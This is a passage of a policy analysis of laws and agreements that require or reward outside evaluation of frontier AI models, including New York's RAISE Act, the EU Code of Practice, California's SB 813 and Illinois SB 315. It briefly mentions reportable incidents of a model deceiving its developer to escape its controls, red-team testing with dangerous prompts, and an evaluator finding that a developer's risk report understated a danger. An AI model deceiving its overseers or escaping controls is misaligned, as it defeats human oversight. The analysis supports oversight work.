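New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law does not.

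New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a developer that hired no evaluator can comply by saying so.

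Even that statement is useful, because customers can then distinguish a developer that never tested from one that tested and reported no pass. The benefit depends on how precise the summaries are, since customers would learn very little from "outside experts contributed." New York also comes close to requiring disclosure without requiring the outside test. An earlier calculation showed that this combination can discourage testing.

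The law gives some legal force to if-then commitments that only the developers themselves used to enforce. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If an evaluator found that a public risk report understated a danger, as METR did with Anthropic's August report, the state could use that finding as a reason to investigate.

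New York also gives a public body confidential access to some of the evidence, which the developers' own agreements do not. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive developers' summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office can share these summaries with other government bodies, and they are exempt from public-records requests. But a developer's own summary is much weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's unredacted report. Large developers will each have to pay a share of the office's costs, much like the pooled levy discussed earlier, although this money will not fund evaluators.

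A bill by state senator Andrew Gounardes would add yearly outside verification with public summaries. It was in committee in July 2026, according to Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*.

### The European Union expects outside evaluation, with exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as one way for developers to show compliance. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code and Meta refused, but the Act binds all four.

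Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full assessment.
- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one.

A developer that relies on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risk. It must also justify the lack of an outside evaluator in its report to the Commission's AI Office. The exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer could qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

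The Code leaves "appropriate" access largely undefined. In their 2026 paper on evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the lowest, the evaluator can only query the model and receives minimal information about it. At the middle level, it gets partial access to the model's internals and substantial information. At the highest, it gets full access to the internals and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues think these levels correspond to the different standards of access in the Code.

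Defined access levels would make contracts easier to compare. A buyer would know that a pass at the highest level was stronger evidence than a pass at the lowest. Contracts would still need to specify the evaluation time separately, because four days with full access can reveal less than four weeks with partial access. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations.

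The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint experts whom the developer has not chosen, and demand access for them. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

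### Agreements with no legal duty behind them

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 lets the companies that signed it choose the evaluator, the access it gets and the consequences of its findings. OpenAI's November agreements meet the accord's terms, but many weaker agreements would too. A joint promise may still ease a developer's fear of being the only one to bear the cost of evaluation, but only if the developer believes its rivals will keep their word.

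In August 2024 the American institute now called CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI also tests models by agreement with their developers. Government staff can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a private evaluator may not have. But these agreements don't let them stop a release, and a developer that dislikes the findings can stop cooperating.

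The table compares the main terms. A dash means that the rule does not settle the matter.

| Rule | Who must undergo evaluation | Who chooses and pays | Evaluator's access | Who sees the report | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Developer | All necessary materials | Developer keeps it; no explicit state right to an unredacted copy | Penalties of up to $3 million for breaking the law |
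| California SB 813 | Nobody | Whoever hires the auditor; pay cannot depend on results | – | – | A court may consider that an audit took place |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Whoever hires the auditor | No right of access, but the report must state gaps | The audited company | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody; large developers disclose what they did | Developer | – | Public gets a summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the framework or misleading the public |
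| EU Code and AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk that sign the Code, with two exceptions | Developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | "Appropriate" access | AI Office | Fines, restriction or recall under the Act |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | – | – | – | – |
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Developers that agree | Government | By agreement | Government and developer; sometimes the public | Developer decides |

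More rules may follow. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, but the developers would still hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Illinois must identify any federal audit rules at least as strict as its own, and a developer could then comply by following those.

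### What a duty to evaluate leaves open

A legal duty to evaluate stops a developer from avoiding bad news by not testing. If every large developer must have an audit, none can drop out unnoticed, which companies could do in the process behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. A developer also has less reason to fear that a rival will save money by skipping the audit.

The law also required pollution audits in Gujarat, but auditors there became far more truthful only under reforms that included assigning them at random, paying them centrally and re-checking their work. The Illinois law includes none of these measures.

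Yearly audits may even strengthen an auditor's wish to please the client. An Illinois auditor that makes a profit of 2 a year from a client, and hopes to keep it for ten years, has 20 to lose. In an earlier example, a possible loss of 10 was enough to end the thorough search. Illinois could reduce the danger with fixed-term contracts and limits on early termination.

Annual audits also suit AI development poorly. A model released at a random point in the year waits six months on average for the next audit, and its developer may have replaced it by then. The audit can still uncover bad practices that would affect the next model, but it comes too late to help customers decide whether to buy the current one at release. The EU's and New York's rules are better timed for that decision because the developer must report by the time it releases the model.

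Fines matter only if they are large compared with what the developer saves by not complying. Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to repair any serious flaw before release, and has just found one. With no fine, it repairs the model only if its share of the harm exceeds 8%, as before. A fine of $3 million, if it were certain to be imposed, would lower that threshold to 7.4%. A fine of 3% of turnover would exceed the $40 million repair cost for any developer with annual revenue above about $1.3 billion, so it would be enough even if the developer bore none of the harm. The developer will discount either fine by the chance that it won't be caught.

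Developers may also treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 813 that tried to avoid this by creating two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. A careful developer could then have earned a distinction that its rivals lacked. The signed law has no second standard for AI systems. If all developers get the same statement of compliance, customers can't use it to reward those that did more.

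A legal minimum helps because it applies to developers that would otherwise have done nothing. It could still make evaluation worse if developers cancelled deeper voluntary work, such as METR's, because they already had an audit. A law can discourage this by requiring developers to list all their outside evaluations, as New York's partly does, so that customers can see when one is dropped.

### Legal protection in return for evaluation

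A legislature can reward developers for having an evaluation instead of requiring one. SB 813 began as such a bill. Its first AI version, from March 2025, let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate gave its developer an *affirmative defence*, which can defeat a claim even if the person suing proves the harm. The law firm Pillsbury called this defence "powerful".

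Legislators weakened the protection in stages. In May 2025 they replaced the defence with a *rebuttable presumption*, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The drafts in CalMatters' record and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) show that legislators removed the presumption in January 2026. Under the signed law, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the whole framework as voluntary.

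Protection from liability is an awkward reward for passing a test, because it is worth more to developers when the test misses more flaws. If the test were perfect, a developer that passed would have no flaw and so no liability to escape.

In the worked example, suppose the developer pays for whichever search it chooses, and a full defence removes its liability once the model passes. The table shows what the developer does and the resulting expected loss to society. The table leaves out the engineering benefit of testing.

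| Developer's share of the harm | No protection | Defence only after a thorough search | Defence after any search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Releases even if flawed: 100 | Releases even if flawed: 100 | Releases even if flawed: 100 |
| 15% | Cursory search: 72.4 | Thorough search: 31.4 | Cursory search: 72.4 |
| 25% | Thorough search: 31.4 | Thorough search: 31.4 | Cursory search: 72.4 |

At a share of 15% and with no protection, the thorough search costs the developer 14.4: 5 for the search, 6.4 for expected repairs and 3 for harm from flaws it misses. The cursory search costs 12.9, so the developer prefers it. A defence that requires the thorough search removes the 3, so the thorough search then costs 11.4 and the developer chooses it instead.

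A defence that accepts any search has the opposite effect on the developer with a 25% share. That developer would have paid for the thorough search to reduce its liability. The certificate now removes that liability at no cost, so the developer chooses the cursory search and society's expected loss more than doubles. The developer with a 5% share does not respond to any version of the defence because it has too little liability for protection to matter, so protection can complement liability but cannot replace it.

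Even the well-designed defence leads to a more thorough search only among developers with a share between about 13% and 18%. Those above 18% would choose the thorough search anyway, and those below 13% don't find it worthwhile even with the defence. These limits depend on the example's numbers, but the reason for them is general. Protection is most useful when a developer faces substantial liability, but not quite enough to make it search thoroughly, and somebody enforces a strict standard.

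Protection from liability can also make a developer less careful after its model passes. A model that passes a thorough search still has a 4.8% chance of a flaw. Suppose that monitoring the model after release costs 2 and lets the developer withdraw and repair a flawed model in time to prevent three quarters of the harm. If the developer is liable for 25% of the harm, it expects monitoring to save it about 4.5 in liability and to cost 3.9, including repairs, so it monitors. If passing gives it a full defence, monitoring saves it nothing, so it stops monitoring, and society's net loss is about 14.

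The California drafts dealt with part of this problem. The developer needed a valid certificate when the injury happened, and the certifying body had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements. But a developer could keep its certificate by not looking for problems, or by not reporting what it found. A rebuttable presumption works better because an injured person could overcome it by proving that the developer had ignored warnings. That person would need evidence, however, and much of it would be in confidential audit reports.

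The signed wording keeps nearly all of the developer's liability, so it does little to make developers less careful, and probably little to encourage testing. In the example, a court would have to halve the liability of the developer with a 15% share before the thorough search became worthwhile. A report under AB 1405 also lists each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to fix it, and an injured person's lawyer could use that list against a developer that did nothing. This poses little risk to a developer that intends to fix what the auditor finds, but it gives other developers a reason to avoid the audit, which no California law requires.

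### Researchers who test without a contract

Some outside researchers test public models without asking the developer. They don't rely on the developer to invite them back, and it has no right to approve their findings. But it can suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service, and the Stanford HAI review described earlier found no developer that fully protected them.

This threat particularly discourages careful work, because someone who tries thousands of dangerous prompts looks more like an attacker than someone who tries ten does. Suppose a thorough search carries a 10% chance of losing an account worth 20 to the researcher, and a cursory search carries none. The expected cost of the thorough search rises from 5 to 7, so finding a flaw must be worth 70 to the researcher instead of 50. Unlike a contracted evaluator, the researcher can lose the account even if the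 search finds nothing.

American law offers outside researchers limited protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-hacking statute. Companies can still sue, and research on whether a model deceives its users may not count as security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought their problems came from companies' terms of service rather than the ban.

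The new state laws don't close this gap. New York exempts accredited universities in the state that do academic research on AI from the duties it places on developers, but that doesn't protect a professor who tests someone else's model. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the new office, which may review them. These incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, but not in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, so a researcher who provokes it in such a test has no incident to report. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct by the auditor, but it doesn't protect someone who reports a flaw in a model.

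The EU Code is more protective. Its signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, whether through legal action or technical means such as closing an account. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases. The developer selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes, so a researcher it rejects may have no protection.

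In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules of good-faith research, and not to suspend their accounts. A university or someone else outside the company could decide who qualifies, which would keep the company from excluding its critics. Malicious users would pose as researchers, but a company could still suspend anyone who used a model's dangerous answers or attacked its customers.

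Unlike the protection that SB 813 once offered, this one leaves the developer's liability unchanged. It also costs the state almost nothing. Its main limit is that someone with an ordinary account has only the lowest of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, and cannot examine training records, unreleased models or a developer's internal use of AI.
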